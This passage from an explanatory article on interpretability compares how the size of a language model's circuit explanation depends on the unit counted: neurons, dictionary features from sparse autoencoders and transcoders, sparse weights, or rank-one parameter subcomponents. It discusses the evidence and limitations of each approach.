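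### From Dallas to Austin

To see whether neuron circuits are readable, the team used the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had already studied this task in a different model using dictionary features.

Arora and colleagues used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and wrote 50 questions of this kind. They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits, which gave 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in earlier work, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the categories Lindsey and colleagues had found.

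They tested the groups by steering, which means multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor and observing the output. Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

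This is good evidence that some neurons have a specific causal role, but weaker evidence about size. The figure of 257 depends on the 0.5% threshold, whereas the 200 neurons for agreement come from a faithfulness curve. The 23 were chosen partly because they were easy to describe. The team also removed 12 neurons by hand from all such circuits, reasoning that they are active in every dataset and carry no task-specific information. But these neurons can have large scores. In another experiment, where the model infers a user's gender, six of the 12 have average scores between 6% and 14%, as high as those of neurons whose descriptions mention gender.

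### Objections to the neuron count

The figure of 200 is a count of pairs of a neuron and a token position. In the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 of layer 19 appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars", so it counts three times. The number of different neurons is therefore smaller than the number of nodes. Dictionary features are counted the same way, so that comparison is fair.

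The agreement tasks are also unusually simple. Every sentence in a task has the same structure, so the subject's number always appears at the same position, and the score compares two forms of one verb. A neuron that boosts "has" and "have" equally doesn't affect that score. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between singular and plural, but not how it comes to expect a verb. Arora and colleagues address these limits with the experiments on unpaired sentences and further case studies on addition, antonyms in nine languages and inferences about users. However, the unpaired sentences come from the same templates, and the case studies rely mainly on descriptions, steering and correlations with known properties of the prompt.

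A count of MLP neurons leaves out attention. In the "secretaries" circuit, middle-layer neurons at the subject represent the noun's number, and late-layer neurons at "cars" help choose the verb form. Only attention can carry the information from one position to the other. Relevance patching follows the values that heads move, but it treats the attention weights as fixed, so it assigns no relevance to whatever made a head attend to the subject. A full explanation needs a separate unit for this part of the computation. The pythia-1b agreement circuit includes one attention head in addition to its 18 neurons. A circuit tracer on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, uses transcoders for the MLP blocks and learned attention units called Lorsa features. It can trace why a unit attends from one position to another.

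The most basic objection is that even in a small set of neurons, a single neuron can have more than one meaning. In the addition experiment, across 10,000 sums, the scores of neuron 10436 in layer 28 pick out answers ending in 7 almost perfectly when its activation is negative. When its activation is positive, the same neuron is associated, less strongly, with answers ending in 6. Llama's neurons can take either sign, and the automatic descriptions treat the two signs separately, but a circuit size counts the neuron once.

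The descriptions can also miss what a neuron does in a circuit. For example, neuron 10677 in layer 21 identifies sums ending in 1 with almost no errors, but its description is about the word "and" before lists.

Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automatically groups a circuit's neurons and describes each group. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method, asking a language model to group the parts by their descriptions. Their method recovered a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. Grouping makes a circuit easier to read but adds another unit to count. The Dallas circuit has 257 neurons, 23 selected neurons or six groups, depending on the stage at which one counts.

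Arora and colleagues argue that researchers who choose dictionaries over neurons should have to justify the choice. Dictionaries rely on assumptions about the geometry and frequency of features that may be wrong, and studies that use them have rarely tested neurons under the same conditions. They also suggest that newer architectures may favour sparse neurons, such as the mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of many smaller MLP blocks. Their experiments don't test this conjecture about why the result holds.

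Later work suggests that neurons and features overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines 13 public transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to imitate an MLP block. Some of their features are close copies of single neurons from a sparsified version of the block, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the incoming and the outgoing weights. In late layers, these features account for more than half of all feature activations and for most of the transcoders' faithfulness to the original model. Where a feature is nearly a neuron, counting either unsurprisingly gives a similar total. The remaining features have no such counterpart, and the paper calls for better methods of attributing the structure they represent.

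## Counting features from a learned dictionary

The argument for counting dictionary features starts from superposition. Suppose a network represents three concepts in an activation vector with two entries, using the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The first entry changes when any of the three concepts is present, so it has no single meaning. Describing the second concept takes both entries, but someone who knows the three directions can describe each concept with just one of them.

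If large models work this way, their natural parts are directions, and the size of an explanation should be the number of parts that each mean one thing. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give this reason for not using neurons in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They also reject whole heads and MLP blocks because such large components do many unrelated jobs.

Human ratings give the argument some support. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, people rated how interpretable parts of Pythia-70M were on a scale from 0 to 100. Features from a circuit for subject–verb agreement averaged 62.3, while "neurons" from the corresponding circuit averaged 30.2. But those "neurons" included coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. The raters were also machine-learning researchers interested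 in AI alignment rather than a random sample of people.

### Three kinds of dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to copy its own input. The input is an activation vector $x$ from one place in the language model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. An encoder computes an activation for every feature in the dictionary, and a decoder adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

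$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its activation, $b$ is a constant vector and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, meaning whatever the sum misses. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise

$$\lVert \epsilon(x) \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|.$$

The second term penalises activity, so only a few features stay active on any one input. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a larger error. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance. An active feature in a sparse autoencoder shows that a direction is present at one place in the model and one token position, but not how the model computed it.

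A transcoder does address the computation, because it learns to predict the vector that leaves an MLP block from the vector that enters it, again with few active features. Each active feature represents one part of this computation, in which a certain pattern in the input causes a certain vector to be added to the output. Because each feature connects the block's input to its output across the nonlinearity, a researcher who holds the attention patterns fixed can calculate the direct effect of one feature on a later one from the model's weights and the two features' own vectors.

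In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues compute the feature activations $a^\ell$ at layer $\ell$, and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$, as

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k,$$

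where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty of $\lambda \tanh(c\, \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert\, a_i)$ for each feature, where $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ collects everything that feature $i$ writes. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, and the total behaves roughly like a count of active features.

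A cross-layer method can count one feature where a per-layer method counts several. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a model should continue with "Denmark". When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a path of length seven made entirely of features for Copenhagen. When they used a cross-layer transcoder, features in the first layer replaced this path. In their comparison, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

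The shorter cross-layer path may be less accurate. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then keep reinforcing each other. The cross-layer version doesn't show this exchange. If the exchange also happens in the model itself, the path is shorter partly because it leaves out a piece of the mechanism, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. Cross-layer features are also larger, with about $L/2$ output vectors each on average in a model with $L$ layers, compared with one for an ordinary transcoder feature.

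### The result that made features look compact

The agreement experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* used sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M. Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. Circuits made of coordinates instead of features needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. Because the smaller circuits also accounted for more of the performance, the gap at equal faithfulness is at least 15-fold. Ablating a few features eliminated the model's ability to do the task, but it took hundreds of coordinates to have the same effect.

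Most of this gap probably comes from a poor choice of coordinates, since Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits about as small as feature circuits. The feature circuits were also helped by the dictionaries' error terms, each of which counts as a single node although it is a vector of 512 numbers. *Sparse Feature Circuits* acknowledges that such a node isn't comparable to one coordinate, and reports results without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach.

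The circuit that the researchers interpreted was less faithful than the headline figure suggests. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", they raised the threshold until the circuit had 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand. Its faithfulness was 0.21, so it covers about a fifth of the performance. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and favour matching verb forms. Others detect where the relative clause begins and help carry the subject's number to the end of it. This account is plausible and fairly general, since more than 85% of the features also appear in the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars".

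A better argument for features comes from an application. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so it learned to rely heavily on gender. They found a circuit of 67 features behind its decisions, read through them and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

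The researchers abandoned the same exercise with coordinates because they could interpret almost none of them. Ablating 55 coordinates chosen with the help of the balanced data raised accuracy to only 75.5%. So the features were useful because a person could judge each one separately, and it mattered little whether there were 67 or 200. The counts of 67 and 86 also follow different rules. A feature in the classifier circuit counts once, however many token positions it is active at, but a feature in the agreement circuit counts once for each position.

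### Graph sizes before and after pruning

Ameisen and colleagues applied cross-layer transcoders to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. For each prompt, they replaced the MLP blocks with the transcoder, added back its reconstruction errors and froze the attention patterns, so the substitute model gave exactly the same output as the original. They then drew an attribution graph whose nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the errors and the likely next tokens. Each edge shows one node's direct effect on another.

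These graphs can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The largest dictionary for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

To reduce a graph to a readable size, they score every node by its influence on the output along all possible paths. Let $A$ be the matrix of edge strengths, made positive and scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The entries of $A^n$ measure influence along paths of $n$ steps, so the total is

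$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Default pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, and the choice of threshold makes a large difference. The table gives results for one prompt, in which the model has to finish the acronym for "The International Advanced Security Group". The score, which they call completeness, is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from identified parts of the graph. It is unrelated to the ablation test of the same name, and here a higher value is better.

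| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then group related features by hand, which reduces the count further. For a similar prompt about "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word starting with D, so the published diagram shows the three features as one box, or supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

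The graphs also omit some of the computation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model continues with "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not that attention found the name by looking up what followed the first "Aunt". The graphs leave out inactive features too, even when their inactivity is part of the explanation. For example, Haiku answers a question about a famous person partly because the familiar name suppresses its features for being unable to answer.

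### Splitting and absorption

The number of features also depends on how finely the dictionary divides concepts. A broad feature in a small dictionary can become several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier work. One dictionary had a single feature active on base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

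Feature absorption occurs when a general feature fails to activate on some of the examples it should cover because more specific features already represent them. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for American cities and another for New York. If the New York direction already includes what the two features share, activating both would increase the sparsity penalty without improving the reconstruction. Training may then leave the general feature inactive on New York. Ameisen and colleagues describe this kind of feature as "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

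They also looked for a single feature that makes Haiku produce the word "during". They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with that word, and found no feature active on all twelve. Features from larger dictionaries were less general. An explanation of one prompt might therefore include one "say during" feature, while an explanation of all twelve would need several for what looks like one behaviour.

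### Incomplete dictionaries and divisible features

Splitting would be a minor problem if dictionaries converged on a definitive list of features as they grew. Leask and colleagues tested whether they do. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Most of their experiments use eight sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each with between 768 and 98,304 features.

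They test completeness by stitching, which means adding the contribution of a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller dictionary's reconstruction and measuring the error again. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. A rise means the smaller dictionary already had that information and it is now counted twice, so they replace the similar features in the smaller dictionary with their counterparts from the larger one. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classify features by the cosine similarity between their directions, using a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2.

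Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error is 3.29 on text where this feature is active and 2.70 elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's error is 2.52 and 2.23. The small dictionary therefore has no feature for some of what the model represents, rather than just a coarser version of every feature in the large one. Each larger dictionary in the series, up to the largest with 12,288 features, added more features of this kind.

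To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder vectors of the first. It was trained to reconstruct each vector from a set of 2,304 meta-features, and used about four per vector on average. The feature for Albert Einstein was a combination of meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

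The decompositions carry information about the features. A language model that read descriptions of a feature's meta-features picked the feature's own description from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-features also resembled the features of ordinary dictionaries of about the same size. This suggests that large dictionaries consist partly of combinations of features that smaller ones list separately.

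The evidence that smaller dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that features are divisible. The meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what makes each feature distinct is missing from its decomposition. The method also uses only the geometry of the directions. A direction can be close to a sum of other directions even if later layers respond to it as a whole. In that case, "Einstein" would be a reasonable unit for explaining what the model does next.

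### How the dictionary's size affects the count

Leask and colleagues illustrate how dictionary size affects feature counts with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and a blue square would activate two. A larger dictionary for the same network might have nine, one for each combination, and a blue square would activate one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary because fewer features are active on each input. With that dictionary, an explanation of how the network handles a blue square shrinks from two features to one, but an explanation that covers every input grows from six to nine.

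The number of active features can stay stable as the dictionary grows. Across the eight GPT-2 dictionaries, size increased 128-fold, but the average number of features active on a token rose only from 35 to 44, while the reconstruction error fell by more than half. Dictionary width also had little effect on the Gemma circuits of Arora and colleagues, so doubling the dictionary size probably won't halve or double the size of the circuit.

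Even when the total stays stable, the features being counted can differ. Forty-four features from a dictionary of 98,304 are on average more specific than 35 from a dictionary of 768, and each takes more bits to identify. The number of active features is also partly a training target. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for totals in the low hundreds because early trials at that level gave graphs they could interpret, and they raised the sparsity penalty for their larger Haiku dictionaries to keep the total from growing. A feature count can therefore be interpreted as a fact about the model only alongside the dictionary's size and sparsity penalty, both of which researchers choose. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

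### Training features that are harder to divide

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tries to prevent divisible features instead of detecting them afterwards. The method trains a dictionary and a meta-dictionary in alternation. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\hat{v}_i$ is the meta-dictionary's reconstruction of it, the feature incurs a penalty of

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v_i - \hat{v}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

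This is close to 1 when the meta-dictionary can rebuild the direction and close to 0 when it can't. The penalty pushes each direction away from its reconstruction. The meta-dictionary then trains on the new directions, and the cycle repeats.

Levinson tested the method on one layer of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 features and 1,800 meta-features. Compared with an ordinary dictionary trained on the same data, the selected version had these results:

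| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength of correlation between features | baseline | 7.5% lower |
| Automatic interpretability score (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Reconstruction error | baseline | 9.3% higher |
| Increase in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations | 2.5% | 3.1% |

The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a feature's description to tell a real example from one with altered tokens. The score improved by 8.6% on Gemma 2 9B, where training was incomplete.

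The gains are modest, and neither of the first two measures tests divisibility directly. When Levinson matched each new feature with its closest ordinary counterpart, the new one scored higher in only 51.6% of pairs. The strongest penalty setting increased the correlation between features instead of reducing it. One of the showcase examples is also not clear-cut. The ordinary dictionary had a single feature for "too", covering both "too hot" and "me too", and joint training produced a feature for each meaning. Both new features scored lower than the single one, at 0.68 and 0.17 compared with 0.73.

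If the method works, it could make circuits larger. An explanation that covers both uses of "too" would list two features from the new dictionary, but only one from the ordinary dictionary. Making units purer can therefore conflict with keeping the list short.

### Two costs that the count leaves out

Describing a circuit as 100 features leaves out the size of the dictionaries they came from. *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses 19 dictionaries for Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features. Together they offer 622,592 features at every token position, compared with 9,728 coordinates in the original activations. The dictionaries have about 640 million weights, while the model has 70 million. For Gemma 2 2B, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with two million features would take about 210 hours on an H100, a processor for AI training. At that model's dimensions, the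 transcoder would have roughly 65 billion weights, about 25 times as many as the model.

Defenders of dictionaries reply that a dictionary needs to be trained only once, and that after it is published anyone can use it for thousands of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues think the simpler circuits justify the compute, and they find that cross-layer transcoders match or outperform per-layer ones when both are trained with the same amount.

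This answer is good about computing time but weaker about size. An explanation of one behaviour can fairly leave out unused features. However, a reader of a neuron circuit can find out exactly what each neuron does from the model's own weights, while each feature comes with additional vectors that are not in the model. A larger dictionary also gives researchers more chances to find a short list of features, which makes a short list less impressive.

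A feature count also leaves out the error that the features don't explain. The largest cross-layer transcoders left a normalised error of 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Haiku. When the 18-layer model ran with the transcoder in place of its MLP blocks and no errors added back, its top next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, which the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

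In an attribution graph, an error node has edges going out but none coming in, so a researcher tracing a computation backwards has to stop there. This usually hides only part of the mechanism, but it hid nearly all of it when Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals. Haiku refused the request. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

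The defence of error nodes is that they make what the features leave unexplained visible and measurable, and that better dictionaries reduce it. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt without passing through an error when they used a cross-layer transcoder, and 37% when they used per-layer transcoders. They also report finding interesting mechanisms despite the errors. They tested these mechanisms by suppressing features in the original model and checking that later features and the output changed as the graph predicted.

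However, adding the errors back guarantees only that the substitute and the model agree on the original prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the activations in both, the effects one layer later were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged more in later layers. Even a short path through a feature graph is therefore a hypothesis about the model's own computation, and longer paths have a greater need for separate testing.

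## Counting weights and pieces of weight matrices

A network uses its weights to compute one activation vector from another, whereas dictionary features belong to a second model. On these grounds, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for explaining the weights directly. An explanation that lists only activations leaves out the computation that produced them. A transcoder does describe a computation, but it uses a different kind of function from the network's, which makes it hard to trace a feature back to the weights that someone would have to edit.

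A weight matrix has no obvious parts to count. GPT-2 small has about 85 million weights in its heads and MLP blocks, far too many to list. Researchers have therefore either trained networks with very few nonzero weights or split the matrices of an ordinary network into simpler ones.

### Networks with few nonzero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero after each training step. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many coordinates.

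A node in these models' circuits is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head (one entry of its query, key or value vector), or a single coordinate of the residual stream at the point where a block reads or writes it. Weight edges connect the nodes. A neuron that reads one coordinate and writes one coordinate makes a circuit of three nodes and two weight edges. The main measure of size is the geometric mean of the number of weight edges across 20 tasks.

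Each task presents the start of a program and two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to choose between ".add" and "+=" based on whether a variable was defined as a set or a string.

To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues give every node an on–off switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at every token position to its average over the training text. Training adjusts the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. An on–off step has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. They then pick the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the correct token.

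This ablation removes more information than the one in the indirect-object study, because an average over all the training text also removes what sentences from a single template have in common.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one (with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted the training text equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Ablating only the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

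Part of the 16-fold gap may come from how edges are counted. The search removes nodes but not individual edges, so if ten coordinates feed ten neurons in a dense model, all 100 weights between them count, even if most have almost no effect. In a sparse model, training has already set most of those weights to zero. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be better, and doing so might narrow the gap.

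### Closing a string with nine weights

The circuit for closing a string is small enough to describe completely:

1. The first MLP block processes the token that opens the string. One neuron has a positive activation for either kind of quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head reads the first neuron's signal into its key and the second neuron's signal into its value.
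3. At the end of the string, the head's query is positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its value. A positive value favours a closing double mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 weight edges. The description treats the query as a constant, which is nearly true. Fixing it at one value across all the training text raised the model's prediction loss only slightly.

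The circuit's four main parts are the two neurons, the query–key channel and the value channel. They have 41 weight edges connecting them to the rest of the network, 9 of which are in the circuit. Those 9 are the weights that matter for closing strings, but a reader who wanted to know everything the four parts do would have to examine all 41.

In GPT-2 small, two neurons, one query–key channel and one value channel together have 6,144 weights. A list of these weights would not be an explanation, because no reader could tell which few matter. An explanation made of single weights is readable only when training has already removed nearly all of the weights.

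The string circuit is unusually tidy, even for a sparse model. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day of a researcher's time for each. The edge totals below include every connection between the listed parts and the network, whether or not the task uses it.

| Task | Parts described | Weight edges |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 |
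| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 |
| Counting nested brackets | 6 | 283 |
| The same, with the parts left out of the description | 65 | 1,500 |

In the bracket task, the model has to end a list with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a later head responds when the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues draw this circuit with 7 nodes and 4 edges. They first removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled two activations by hand to compensate. They warn that these steps can hide superposition.

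The simplified account still led to a correct prediction. If the model takes an average, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite error. These tests are better evidence for the mechanism than the edge count is, because they use the whole network and inputs that the team had not used to find the circuit.

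### Doubts about the sparse circuits

Gao and colleagues don't claim that their circuits are fully faithful. They compare their test with causal scrubbing, a stricter standard with two requirements. First, swapping two activations of a node should make no difference if they mean the same thing under the explanation. Second, if a node is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its activation with any value it takes on the training text should make no difference. The circuits met the first requirement on only some tasks. In early experiments, the second was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

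They defend mean ablation against the common alternative of swapping in activations from a paired prompt. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations therefore never disturbs the name, so the resulting circuit can omit the part of the network that copies it. Early experiments with paired prompts gave better scores but less satisfying circuits.

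The larger limitation is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. To explain an existing dense model, they train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP block. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model's probability of choosing the other mark rose sharply. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect.

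These results are preliminary, and they bring back the problem that counting weights was supposed to avoid. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge can be seen as a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. The nine weights are exact for the sparse model, but how well they explain a dense model depends on how well the learned bridges translate between the two.

### From whole networks to rank-one pieces

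Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained network and writes its weights as a sum of simpler parts. The aim is for each input to need only a few of them. The method has gone through three versions:

- *Attribution-based parameter decomposition* used parts that each had as many entries as the whole network, and judged by attribution which of them an input needed. Every additional part took as much memory as another copy of the model.
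- *Stochastic parameter decomposition* split each weight matrix separately into subcomponents. It trained a second network to predict which ones an input needs, and tested the predictions with random ablations. Its developers worked mainly with toy models.
- *Adversarial parameter decomposition* adds ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible, and a penalty on subcomponents that serve too many purposes. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it and used it on a complete, though small, language model.

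The adversarial version begins by writing each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a subcomponent. It measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is present in the incoming vector and adds that amount of $u_c$ to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The matrix $\Delta$ holds whatever the subcomponents miss, and a penalty keeps it small. Training then repeats these steps:

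1. A second network reads the model's activations and gives every subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token position.
2. Each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask $m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$, where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If $g_c$ is 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If $g_c$ is 0, the mask can remove it, keep it or leave any fraction of it.
3. The program draws some values of $r_c$ at random. It finds others by gradient ascent, looking for the combination that changes the model's output most.
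4. It adjusts the subcomponents and the second network so that the output stays close to the original in both cases, while a penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

It must be possible to ablate the unimportant subcomponents in any combination without changing the output, which is stricter than requiring only that they can all be ablated together. Suppose one subcomponent raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all the excluded parts at once could leave both out of the explanation. Removing only one shifts the logit by 3, so both are important under the stricter rule.

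The same rule excludes a trivial kind of explanation that has one part for every training example, built to reproduce the right output on that example alone. Each example would need only one part, so the explanation would look extremely short but reveal nothing about the network. With masks in any combination, parts made for other examples would sometimes be switched on too and make the output wrong.

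### Why rank one does not guarantee simplicity

A rank-one matrix looks like the simplest possible piece, since two vectors specify it. But two unrelated pieces can add up to a single rank-one matrix if they share a direction:

$$u v_A^\top + u v_B^\top = u\,(v_A + v_B)^\top.$$

Suppose $v_A$ detects an opening bracket, $v_B$ detects a woman's name, and the bracket and the name never occur at the same position. Only one of the two is needed at a time, so merging them doesn't increase the number of important subcomponents on any input. The penalty on importance therefore doesn't favor separating them, and if they were merged, two mechanisms would be counted as one.

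Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions. A subcomponent would take part in two unrelated computations, one when its input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency of use. If importances are all 0 or 1, and $s_c$ is the number of token positions in a batch where subcomponent $c$ is important, the penalty is proportional to

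$$\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c).$$

A merged subcomponent that is important at 64 positions contributes about 385 to this sum. Two separate subcomponents, each important at 32 positions, contribute about 323 together. The frequency term therefore favours the split, while the other penalty is 64 in both cases.

The penalty doesn't always succeed. In the final decomposition, one subcomponent in the first layer responds to women's names and related words but also to other contexts, perhaps scientific ones. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the penalty largely by trial and error and have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

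### What the decomposition contains

Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. After training, 9,972 of these were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. About 205 of the live subcomponents, or 2.1%, are important at a typical token position.

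At this model's dimensions, a subcomponent of an attention matrix has 1,536 numbers, and a subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840. The 205 active subcomponents therefore contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers in total, or 1% to 3% as many as the matrices they came from. All the live subcomponents together contain between 15 and 38 million, so the full list isn't clearly shorter than the original weights, and the saving comes from needing only a small part of it at a time.

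When the team varied the number of subcomponents available from half to four times the original number, between 6,500 and 7,000 were live, meaning that they activated at least once in a million tokens. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of live features grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This is good evidence that subcomponents don't split as features do. The count does depend on the definition of "live", since the main decomposition has between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents by this definition and 9,972 by the other.

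The number of subcomponents can stay stable while the subcomponents themselves change. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart, the cosine similarity averaged 0.48 for the output vectors and 0.52 for the input vectors. Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way averaged 0.81, but those trained on the model's final output, as the decomposition is, averaged only 0.44. The team suspects that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

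The method also needs a second network to predict the importances. At its published dimensions, this network has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It determines which subcomponents count as active, although unlike a transcoder, it doesn't replace any of the model's computation.

Because subcomponents are pieces of the weights, researchers can edit them. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons. They replaced its output vector with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model completes emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked without any training examples, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced fewer side effects, and the team acknowledges picking a favourable case.

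### One attention computation across several heads

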